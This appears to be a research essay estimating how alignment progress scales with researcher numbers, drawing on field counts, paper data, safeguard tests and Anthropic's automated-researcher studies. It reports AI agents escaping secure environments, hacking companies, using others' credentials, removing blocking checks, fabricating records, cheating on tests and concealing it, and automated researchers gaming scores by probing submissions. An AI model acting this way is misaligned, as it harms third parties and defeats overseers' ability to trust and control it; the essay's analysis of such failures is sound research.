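Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in the existing proposals. Most of the proposals assume that a person can judge each of the easier questions correctly, but experts will still disagree on some of them, such as how much researchers can learn about a large model from an experiment on a much smaller, deliberately misaligned one. The proposals also lack a good way to combine the answers when they are uncertain and their uncertainties are related.

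Researchers could study both gaps experimentally. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data. Physicists from other specialities could then try to reproduce those results with the system's help, and string theorists would know whether the attempts had succeeded.

### Conceptual work on superhuman systems

Alignment research includes defining agency, analysing how advanced systems might go wrong and assembling the overall argument that a system is safe. Dovetail, a group that works on mathematical theories of agents, writes in *Pre-paradigmatic* that the field has no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods. Many of Dovetail's projects are therefore attempts to find definitions. The group does think people broadly agree on which problems need a framework.

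Carlsmith has met people who think such work is basically the only kind of alignment research that matters, and others who think it is basically irrelevant. He expects safe superintelligence to need a good deal of it, but is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. That system could then help with the rest.

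Some conceptual questions also become experimental ones. Deceptive alignment was only a theoretical topic until models became capable enough for researchers to test for parts of it.

### Increasingly solvable, or still too fuzzy to check

Leike is more optimistic than he has ever been, though he says nobody has solved the problem of aligning superintelligence. He writes that researchers are working "on easy mode" because they can still read and understand what their models produce. His optimism rests on the smaller goal of building a system that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust to do it well. They can check its work because alignment research is their own field.

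Fuzzy judgement might still hold such a system back. In Leike's experience, his team spends a very small fraction of its time on decisions that depend on research taste. If AI systems turn out to have poor taste, he suggests, they could try many things, including many a good researcher would skip, and then repeat the most interesting experiments to see which results hold up.

Bowkis and colleagues think judgement is harder to separate out than this suggests. Even a routine test for bad behaviour involves choosing which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to read an ambiguous transcript. These choices may take little time, but they determine whether the result means anything.

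They also think the most important judgement comes at the end, when somebody has to estimate how likely a new system is to be *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't put the system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to infer its behaviour from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

A body of such evidence can look much stronger than it is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, then reads ten reassuring papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher.

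Ten more papers that rely on the same theory would barely change that 5%. One study that reduced the doubt about the theory from 10% to 5% would lower the 5% to about 2.6%. This is one way lacking a framework can lower returns, because researchers who can't tell which assumptions their results share may publish twice as much without becoming much more certain.

Scientists in other fields have been able to correct bad assumptions later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea after experiments and then relativity undermined it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on later correction, because a developer who trusts an overconfident assessment could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

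Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work. Transformer quotes him as saying that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because AI has improved so smoothly that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage.

Evidence from models that people can still understand and correct supports Leike's claim that developers can fix many failures once they have measured them. It can't settle this disagreement, though, because Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about failures that nobody would notice, and success in fixing visible failures is little evidence about hidden ones.

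Estimates of how much work remains differ widely. The same article reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, now puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. The forum post *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that the work is 10–20% done and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate. Another researcher adds little if Garriga-Alonso is right that current methods are enough, but if the forum post is right, most of the useful work remains to be done.

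### Returns in young disciplines

Nineteenth-century mathematics and physics provide some evidence on whether returns are worse when a discipline is young. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested Rescher's logarithmic law on publication data from both disciplines. The law fitted except in their early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better.

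The two laws predict quite different returns from adding people to a discipline. Under a square-root law, quadrupling the number of people always doubles the number who make first-rate contributions. Under a logarithmic law in its simplest form, going from 100 people to 400 gives only 30% more first-rate contributors, and going from 10,000 to 40,000 gives 15% more. Returns diminished in the early phases too, but less steeply than later.

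This fits Cotton-Barratt's expectation that returns are better than logarithmic early on. It is evidence against the idea that a field's immaturity makes extra researchers less useful, but it doesn't support proportional returns. If the square-root law held for the field's rate of progress, λ would be 0.5.

Measured returns depend heavily on which output is counted. Wagner-Döbler found constant or even increasing returns in mathematics when he looked at new formulas, theorems and axioms. The number of first-rate contributors fluctuated rather than growing smoothly with manpower, which he took as a sign that science advances in cycles. Returns measured over a few good years could therefore be a very poor guide to the next few.

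There are two reasons to be careful in applying this to alignment. First, physics already had a shared framework in 1800, since physicists had been building on Newton for more than a century, so an early phase in this study isn't the same as a period without a framework. Second, later generations may remember pioneers partly for having come first, which would make early returns look better than they were.

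### When a field grows large

Growth may create a different problem by making it harder for new ideas to take hold. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that when a field produces too many papers, overloaded readers judge each new one by how it relates to famous papers, so authors present their work that way too. New ideas also compete for attention, and none may keep it long enough to spread through the field.

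They tested this on about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations between them. They measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field had about 10,000 new papers a year, and 5.7% when it had 100,000. Across all subjects, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers was also more stable in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 at 100,000.

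They also looked at whether new papers replaced older work or built on it. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing its references. The last column below is their estimated share of highly disruptive papers multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers a year | Share that disrupt more than they develop | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
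|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If papers are a rough stand-in for researchers, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.6 for the first tenfold increase and 0.2 for the second. On these figures, large fields produce more new directions than small ones, but the effort needed for each one rises quickly as a field grows.

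These numbers depend on the disruption index, which is disputed. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) shows that papers look less disruptive over time simply because reference lists have grown longer. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes much of a reported decline to papers that get the maximum disruption score because their references are missing from the database. Both criticisms are about changes over time, but they matter here because fields usually grow as they age. They don't affect the finding about the stability of the top 50.

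Older fields might also settle on a few papers for good reasons. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, find that a tenfold increase in a field's size goes with a 0.09 rise in the correlation between successive rankings of its most-cited papers, even after allowing for the calendar year. About 15 years of ageing goes with the same rise. They can't rule out that small fields explore until they find something fruitful, and then grow because of it. A stable list doesn't prove stagnation. The most-cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976, and they accept that the field has advanced since then.

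### Founders and crowds

The two studies together suggest that people who join a young, small field have a better chance of starting something new than people who join a large one. Alignment is probably still small enough for this to apply. But alignment researchers publish alongside the rest of machine learning, so a newcomer's paper may have to compete for attention in a very large field.

Researchers can converge on one approach without a shared framework, and an agreed benchmark may be enough to draw them to it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes research by Koch and Peterson on how several approaches to AI faded soon after deep learning took off around 2014. They attribute this partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning, because the safest way to get a top score was to make small improvements to methods that already worked. Deep learning turned out to be extremely productive,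 so researchers may have been right to converge on it, but other approaches had less chance to show what they could do.

Alignment researchers could do the same with the failures they can measure. UK AISI and Resolution, who want more theory, complain that this is already happening, as do critics from other disciplines. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes one such criticism, that AI safety proposals have converged on "a narrow set of technical solutions".

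Returns therefore probably vary between kinds of work. Someone who joins a post-training team can expect steady results, though these may be less useful for much stronger systems. A new line of conceptual research is less likely to duplicate others' work, but the researcher may never find out whether it succeeded. The field's immaturity seems to do more harm by making it hard to tell which of newcomers' results are worth building on than by leaving them with nothing to do.

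### How to tell that a framework had formed

One possible sign of a shared framework is that researchers start using the same ideas together. *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution* (Chavalarias and Cointet, 2013) used digital libraries to trace how scientific fields develop, and found that they become more cohesive after they emerge. Someone could look for the same trend in alignment papers, although researchers following a fashion would also produce it.

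A better test would give the same set of results to researchers from rival approaches and ask each of them separately which results were real progress. Carlsmith notes that people currently disagree about which existing alignment research is good. If the researchers' answers began to match, the field would have something close to an accepted standard.

Successful predictions would be stronger evidence. Before a company finishes training a more capable model, researchers could use their theory to predict when the model will behave badly, including in situations that ordinary tests don't cover. Supporters of other approaches would say in advance what result would change their minds. If the predictions came true and these supporters adopted the theory, the field would have united around it much as electricity researchers united around Franklin's theory after it explained the Leyden jar.

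Nobody can yet run this test on systems far beyond human ability. The nearest substitute is one Carlsmith describes for physics problems. Researchers train a model on easy problems, then test it on harder ones they can still check, as evidence about how it will do on problems too hard for them to check. A theory that predicted such results for successive generations of models would give people some reason to trust it for the first generation whose work they couldn't check.

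## What happened to output and results as the field grew

Alignment research has grown quickly, so its history might show what extra researchers achieve. Finding out requires counting the researchers and measuring either their output or its results, but all three are hard to measure.

### How many people there are

In 2022 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, a field somewhat broader than alignment. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the number at about 600, in 67 active organisations. He listed the organisations he could find, then guessed the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications.

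One academic commented that this really measures how many people work at AI safety organisations. It misses many Chinese groups, as well as university researchers who work on safety without using the label. The academic's own centre was listed with 10 people, but the academic would have said 18.

The growth rate is less certain than the total. The 2025 list uses each organisation's present size for every past year, so it shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010. The listed organisations that were active in 2022 add up to 386 people for that year, instead of 300. By that count, the field grew 1.6-fold in three years rather than twofold. But if the figure of about 150 mentioned earlier is right for 2022, the field grew fourfold.

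Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen between his two posts. The estimate for 2016, for example, went from under 50 to over 100. The reader suggested that the latest figure may be 50–100% too low if McAleese keeps finding people he had missed. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations, but had also changed his assumption about how they grow.

Safety researchers at companies are especially hard to count. McAleese's list gives Anthropic 40. In March 2026 the business intelligence firm Glass.ai found 119 there, and 373 among the more than 11,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai included security staff, people on temporary fellowships and people who report bugs for a reward. Three of the companies still called the figures too low,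 but wouldn't give their own.

### How many papers they write

A 2026 project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

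| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 15.5-fold between 2022 and 2025 because the conferences accepted about 2.5 times as many papers overall and the share of them that were about safety rose sixfold.

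*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified papers from ten conferences, including these three, and found a similar share for 2025, 6.4%. The shares for 2020 differ more, because small differences in what counts as safety matter a lot when there are only a few dozen papers. As a result, safety's share grew about ninefold between 2020 and 2025 in the first classification and about thirteenfold in Silva's.

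Interpretability is the largest topic in the first classification, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Only 27 cover theories of agents and their goals, which Soares wants more people to study. Much of that work appears only on forums and in reports, so conference papers are a poor measure of it.

### Why the papers don't show increasing returns

If the number of researchers doubled while yearly papers rose 15.5-fold, then 2^λ = 15.5 and λ is about 4. At that exponent, ten times as many researchers would make progress roughly 9,000 times as fast, so the comparison is clearly flawed.

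The main problem is that most of the papers come from people McAleese didn't count. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers the project could check had one. Papers with such a connection therefore rose 30-fold, while papers without one rose from 4 to 804. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* gives a sense of how many people this involves, having found 20,690 authors behind 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics, though many of them presumably contributed to only one.

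Some of the growth may also come from relabeling existing kinds of work. Silva counts research on aligning, interpreting or securing "highly capable systems" as safety, but puts work on making narrower systems robust in a different class. So a researcher who protected image classifiers from misleading inputs in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 may count as having moved into AI safety without changing their interests much.

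Comparing papers with the people who wrote them removes the first problem. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, do this for computer science as a whole, using the identity

papers = authors × average papers per author

If each paper is divided equally among its authors, so that each author of a four-author paper is credited with a quarter of a paper, growth in the number of authors explains 98.9% of the growth in papers between 2022 and 2025 (on a logarithmic scale). Average output per author barely changed. Treating this relationship as an estimate of λ would give 1.01, or almost exactly proportional returns.

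That would also be a mistake, because the identity includes only people who have published, so a newcomer who publishes nothing lowers neither number. If two teams write the same paper, as in Trammell's example, it counts as two papers.

The average also stayed stable while the group of people publishing changed greatly. About two-thirds of the authors active in 2025 had first posted a computer science paper after 2021, and they averaged 0.33 papers each that year. People who had published in both 2021 and 2025 averaged 0.99 in 2025, up 41% from 2021. Li and colleagues mention AI writing tools as one possible influence on output, but they don't test this. If such tools did help, they would have raised papers per person regardless of the field's size.

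Even a correct count of papers would be a poor measure of progress on alignment. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, which suggests that newcomers mostly work on problems whose solutions can be graded. The remaining difficulty may lie in other problems.

### How hard it is to defeat the safeguards

A better measure would be whether AI systems have become safer. The clearest improvement is in safeguards, the protections that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. UK AISI employs experts to find general ways around them. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time the experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase.

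The 40-fold increase in the time needed to break through is a real result, since an independent team measured it by attacking the systems. But UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also says that its experts broke through in every system they tested, and that the time needed has risen only for certain models and categories of request. A 40-fold increase in time also doesn't mean 40 times as much safety, because it might stop most casual users but hardly delay a determined group with a week to spare.

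Differences between companies also make it hard to credit the improvement to new research. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, tested four leading models under identical conditions. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the most secure model would cost more than a hundred times as much to defeat as the least secure. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the weaker companies could fix the problems with existing methods. If one of them caught up this way, the cost of defeating its safeguards could rise a hundredfold without any new discovery.

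Safeguards are also only part of alignment. Testing them shows whether a model follows its developer's rules when a user tries to make it break them, but shows much less about what the model does when nobody is attacking it.

### Developers' own tests

Companies also test how their models behave in ordinary use, and Leike's account of Anthropic's results suggests rapid improvement. OpenAI published a more cautious account of such tests in December 2026, saying that newer models are better at recognising a test, so a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

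Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar cases from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they know somebody is watching.

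The models' success rate depended on how they interpreted the test's purpose. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test to real cases only roughly, and that six models is a small sample.

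A score can therefore change even if the model's behaviour in real use doesn't. Suppose a model guesses right in half of its attempts and scores about 42%. A successor that guesses right in three-quarters of its attempts, but is otherwise identical, would score about 52%. A company could easily mistake that ten-point gain for a year's progress in alignment.

OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for bad behaviour. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the agents' findings depend on their access and resources, and don't show how often the problems occur in real use.

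Returns are hard to measure because extra researchers can make the record look worse by finding more of a model's failures. Suppose a model has 100 ways of misbehaving and its developer finds 20 of them. The next model has only 60, but the developer has hired more researchers and they find 24. The number of known failures has risen by 20% even though the actual number has fallen by 40%.

### The incidents of 2026

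AI systems did some alarming things in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was using internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Chris Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes how agents running on the two companies' models also took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. UK AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

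These incidents show that current methods don't reliably stop capable agents from taking unauthorised actions, so the field's growth has not yet solved the problem. They don't show that the added researchers achieved nothing, because nobody knows what the same agents would have done without their work. Some were also containment failures, which better security might have prevented even if the models behaved no better.

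No AI system in 2022 could have hacked a company, so the absence of such incidents that year doesn't show that alignment was better then. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports UK AISI's estimate that the length of cybersecurity task that leading models can complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months. A few months earlier, the institute had estimated eight months. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours to pass a test that the institute's experts had spent five months preparing and had hoped to use for several months, according to Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*.

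If task length doubles every 4.7 months, tasks become about six times as long in a year. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing something unauthorised in each hour of work, and a year of alignment research halves this to 0.5%. If the tasks it does alone lengthen from one hour to six over that year, its chance of doing something unauthorised during a task still triples, from 1% to about 3%.

According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Researchers could therefore be improving their monitoring methods and still be getting less able to monitor these systems.

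Decisions to delay or withhold a model would be no easier to interpret. A company might hold one back because it behaves worse than earlier models, or because better tests found a problem that earlier tests would have missed.

### Who can direct the newcomers

Newcomers may also have trouble finding useful work. Kidd argued in 2023 that the field was short of research leads. Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire enough research managers. One new arrival at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute enabled it to hire five more people immediately, despite a long hiring freeze. Few alignment organisations had started, even though a great many people wanted to work in the field.

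Because alignment has so little "ground truth", Kidd thinks a useful project needs someone who understands which danger it addresses and how it is supposed to help, and who can change direction when a new kind of AI appears. Engineers can contribute without this understanding, and short courses can train them in large numbers.

The shortage of leads would limit growth much like the ceiling in Trammell's model. If a field has 50 leads and each can direct five other people, it can use 300 people. Growing from 150 to 300 people could double its output, but growing from 300 to 600 would add nothing if none of the newcomers were leads. The field could use all 600 only if at least 50 of the 300 newcomers were leads.

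A 2026 review of hiring in AI safety projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete fellowships that year, several times the number of full-time technical researchers in McAleese's count. Many of these fellowships admit fewer than 3% of applicants. Yet hiring managers reported that experienced researchers were so scarce that they could take on only juniors who needed very little supervision.

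MATS says about 80% of those who attended before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organisations. If other programmes did as well, 2,000 graduates would include 200 founders, and the shortage of research leads might not last long. But MATS is unusually selective, and not every founder can direct research.

The 2026 classification credits MATS with leading 48 safety papers since 2019, more than any other organisation. Google DeepMind led 42, though its staff helped write 107. The classification credits training programmes generously, even when they were only thanked in a paper. Because MATS pairs trainees with experienced mentors, we also can't tell from the papers how much the trainees would have achieved alone.

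Mentors seem to matter in computer science generally. Li and colleagues found that people whose first paper had an experienced co-author were 19 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years than people whose co-authors were all new. Experienced researchers may choose more promising beginners, so mentoring may not have caused the difference.

The growth in papers is some evidence against a severe shortage of people to lead research projects. Safety papers could hardly have risen 15-fold in three years if every project needed a lead from the small group Kidd had in mind. Most of the papers came from outside the dedicated organisations, probably many of them from university groups that already had professors to supervise students. But Kidd's argument is mainly about whether leads can choose the problems that matter for much more capable systems, and the growth in papers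 doesn't show whether these professors can.

### Whether a few people do most of the work

Research output is usually spread very unevenly among researchers. According to *Price's law*, the number of people who write half of a field's publications is the square root of its total number of authors, so 10 people out of 100 would write half the papers, and 20 out of 400. If each prolific author writes as much in a large field as in a small one, output grows with the square root of the field's size, which gives λ = 0.5.

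*Lotka's law* describes the whole distribution. The number of people who write x papers is

authors with x papers = C / xⁿ

where C is the number who write exactly one and n is usually about 2. In 2022 McAleese found that n = 2.3 fitted six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. About 80 people had posted once, which implies about 16 who posted twice and six who posted three times.

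The two laws give different estimates of how concentrated the work is. If nobody posted more than six times, McAleese's version of Lotka's law gives about 109 authors and 163 posts. The ten most active people would have written roughly a quarter of those posts, compared with half under Price's law.

Studies of other fields have generally found that Lotka's law fits well and Price's law doesn't. Li and colleagues' figures for computer science are consistent with this. About 309,000 people published in 2025, so under Price's law the top 555 would have written half of the papers, or about 137 each after splitting credit with their co-authors. The 2,512 most productive authors actually wrote about 11%.

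McAleese pointed out that under Lotka's law, doubling C doubles the number of people at every level of productivity and so doubles total output, which would make λ equal to 1. But this assumes that newcomers are as likely as existing researchers to be prolific, which someone who expects diminishing returns would deny. The law describes how output is spread among the people in a field at one time, so it can't be used to predict what happens when more people join.

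McAleese warned that more posts don't necessarily mean faster progress. Lotka's law gives a different answer if progress depends mostly on the single best contributor. With n = 2.3, the most productive person in a field of 200 would be expected to write about 1.7 times as much as the most productive person in a field of 100. This is Kortum's Pareto tail with α = 1.3, and it corresponds to a λ of about 0.77. The estimate is still based on how much people write, and the person with the best idea may write very little.

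### Trying to estimate λ

With two measurements of people and output, λ is the logarithm of the growth factor in output divided by the logarithm of the growth factor in people. If output is measured by safety papers, which rose 15.5-fold from 2022 to 2025, the estimate of λ depends almost entirely on how many people were in the field at the start.

| Full-time researchers in 2022 | Growth to about 600 in 2025 | Implied λ |
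|---|---|---|
| 150 (other estimates from the time) | 4-fold | 2.0 |
| 300 (McAleese's 2022 estimate) | 2-fold | 4.0 |
| 386 (from McAleese's 2025 list) | 1.6-fold | 6.1 |

McAleese's range for 2022 was 99 to 558 people, which would put the implied λ anywhere from about 1.5 to more than 30. Measuring safeguards or incidents instead of papers wouldn't narrow this range. Safeguards improved greatly over the same period while incidents became more serious, so λ would be very high if measured by safeguards and negative if measured by incidents.

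Better counts wouldn't be enough either, because between 2022 and 2025 researchers also got more money and far better models to study and to help with their work. The formula includes these in its constant, but they rose along with N, so their effects are hard to separate from that of N. Erdil and colleagues had the same difficulty with 67 years of American productivity data, and alignment has only a few years of rough estimates. The record is compatible with a λ of 1 or 0.3, or with a λ of 0 for the work that Soares considers decisive.

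Keeping some old models would let researchers compare alignment methods without the models changing too. They could apply the best methods of 2022, 2024 and 2026 to the same frozen model, then have an independent team look for failures. Any improvement would come from better methods. The results wouldn't directly show how well the methods work on more capable systems, but they would give the field a measure of progress that doesn't depend on counting papers.

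Estimating λ would also require varying the number of researchers on purpose. A funder could take 30 alignment problems of similar size and randomly assign one, two or four teams to each. After two years, judges who didn't know how many teams had worked on each problem would score the combined results. If four teams made twice as much progress as one, λ would be about 0.5 for problems of that kind. UK AISI already has a list of separate problems and more good applicants than it could fund, so the idea is plausible. The experiment would be expensive with people and much cheaper with AI agents.

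## What experiments with multiplied AI researchers show

With AI agents, an experimenter can come close to giving a hundred researchers a problem and two days, then repeating the same test with two hundred. People can't be tested this way because their training differs and they would remember the first attempt. The experimenter can choose how many agents to start and when to stop them, give them all identical starting knowledge, and begin a second run from the same point as the first.

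In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two studies in which teams of *automated researchers* worked on alignment. Automated researchers are AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and report results with little human help. Both studies used *gradable problems*, which are problems where a computer can score success.

### Learning from a weaker model

The April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, examined a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model labeled training examples, making many mistakes, and the task was to find how a model eight times its size could best learn from those labels. In the main test, the small model labeled which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was performance gap recovered, where 1 means the larger model does as well as it would with correct labels.

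Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Then nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents tackled the same problem. They worked separately but shared their findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. They reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 combined hours of work. Compute and model usage cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had several advantages. They could invent new methods, while the people tuned old ones. They worked about seven times as many hours as two people working eight-hour days, who would have put in about 112 hours. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

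Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different broad research direction in one setup and let the agents choose their own in another. The team with assigned directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score.

The undirected agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the model learn from its own predictions. To measure the variety of ideas, the researchers had Claude sort each one into one of eleven families, then calculated the *entropy* of the result in bits. Nine agents in nine different families would give about 3.2 bits, and nine in the same family would give 0. Entropy fell quickly among the undirected agents but not among the directed ones.

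This looks like the duplication that Jones expects to push λ below 1, because nine agents pursuing two or three ideas are not making nine independent attempts. However, the comparison used only one team of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to luck.

In smaller runs during development, more detailed guidance seemed to hurt the agents' performance. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse, partly because the ideas again clustered around a few directions and partly because many that sounded sensible didn't work. Agents given a fixed sequence of steps also did worse than agents given none.

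### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so they could ignore the weak model. On coding questions, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also discovered that they could find a correct label by changing one answer, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether the score rose.

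None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues conclude that people should test the agents' ideas on completely new data.

They did some of this themselves. The best idea also worked on the maths and coding questions, but another worked only on maths. They then used Anthropic's own training systems to test an idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. The idea had previously scored 0.78, more than three times as high as the human effort, but the gain on Sonnet 4 was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the idea badly, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out what the model already knew.

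### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (disguising a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, using small models that anyone can download. They had 48 hours, or until they stopped improving.

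Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Three to five tests then measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method had closed. The method's combined score was zero if any one test showed no improvement. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor checked their code before they could run it.

Most teams tried between 150 and 220 methods. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking, where the team tried only 44 methods. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not known about and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

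The study also collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the ten failures from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, so *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the paper with a narrower title, calls them "one-shot".

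The agents may well have better ideas than people, but their winning all seven contests is only weak evidence of this, because they had many more ideas. There were about four human ideas per failure and about 150 from the agents. If all 154 were equally likely to be the best, the agents would win each contest with probability 150/154, or about 97%, and would win all seven about 83% of the time.

Having 150 attempts is an advantage, though, and a cheap one. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chips, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour, so one researcher's pay would cover about 37 agents. Even at λ = 0.5, 37 agents would make progress about six times as fast as one.

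The study's results for commercial models were also more encouraging. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. In April the researchers had applied an idea from small models to a large one, whereas here the agent worked directly on the large model. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures.

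### How many agents

Neither study varied the number of agents while keeping everything else the same. Wen and colleagues used nine agents in both teams. Chen and colleagues used five in most runs, eight in one side experiment and twelve in another, but those teams also had different tasks and computing budgets. We therefore can't estimate λ from these studies, even for gradable problems.

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. That assumes returns stay close to proportional far beyond nine agents. The serial steps within each experiment also limit how much time can be saved. If 1,000 agents shared the original 800 hours, each would have 48 minutes, but a single training run could take nearly two hours.

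In the August study, five agents working on sycophancy reached a best score of 23% after 150 methods when they could read one another's results, and 17% when they could not. This is only a hint that agents benefit from working together, because each figure comes from a single run and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than six percentage points.

The evidence on how a team progresses over time is better. Across the ten main runs, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. Chen and colleagues also had twelve agents work for a week on each of two larger models, trying to reduce ten failures at once.

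| Time | Best score, 32-billion-parameter model | Best score, 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

On the larger model, the agents found their best method with 80 hours left, and none of their next 112 submissions beat it. A rule against refusing harmless requests limited the scores. On the smaller model, one submission scored 48 but broke this rule, so the best acceptable score was 21.6.

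This pattern resembles Kortum's random draws, in which new records become rarer as attempts accumulate. It doesn't show that λ is low, because a single agent would slow down too. If the result depends only on how many methods a team has tried, twenty-four agents would reach the same plateau in half the time twelve would take, which is what λ = 1 means. They would then spend more of the run making no further progress.

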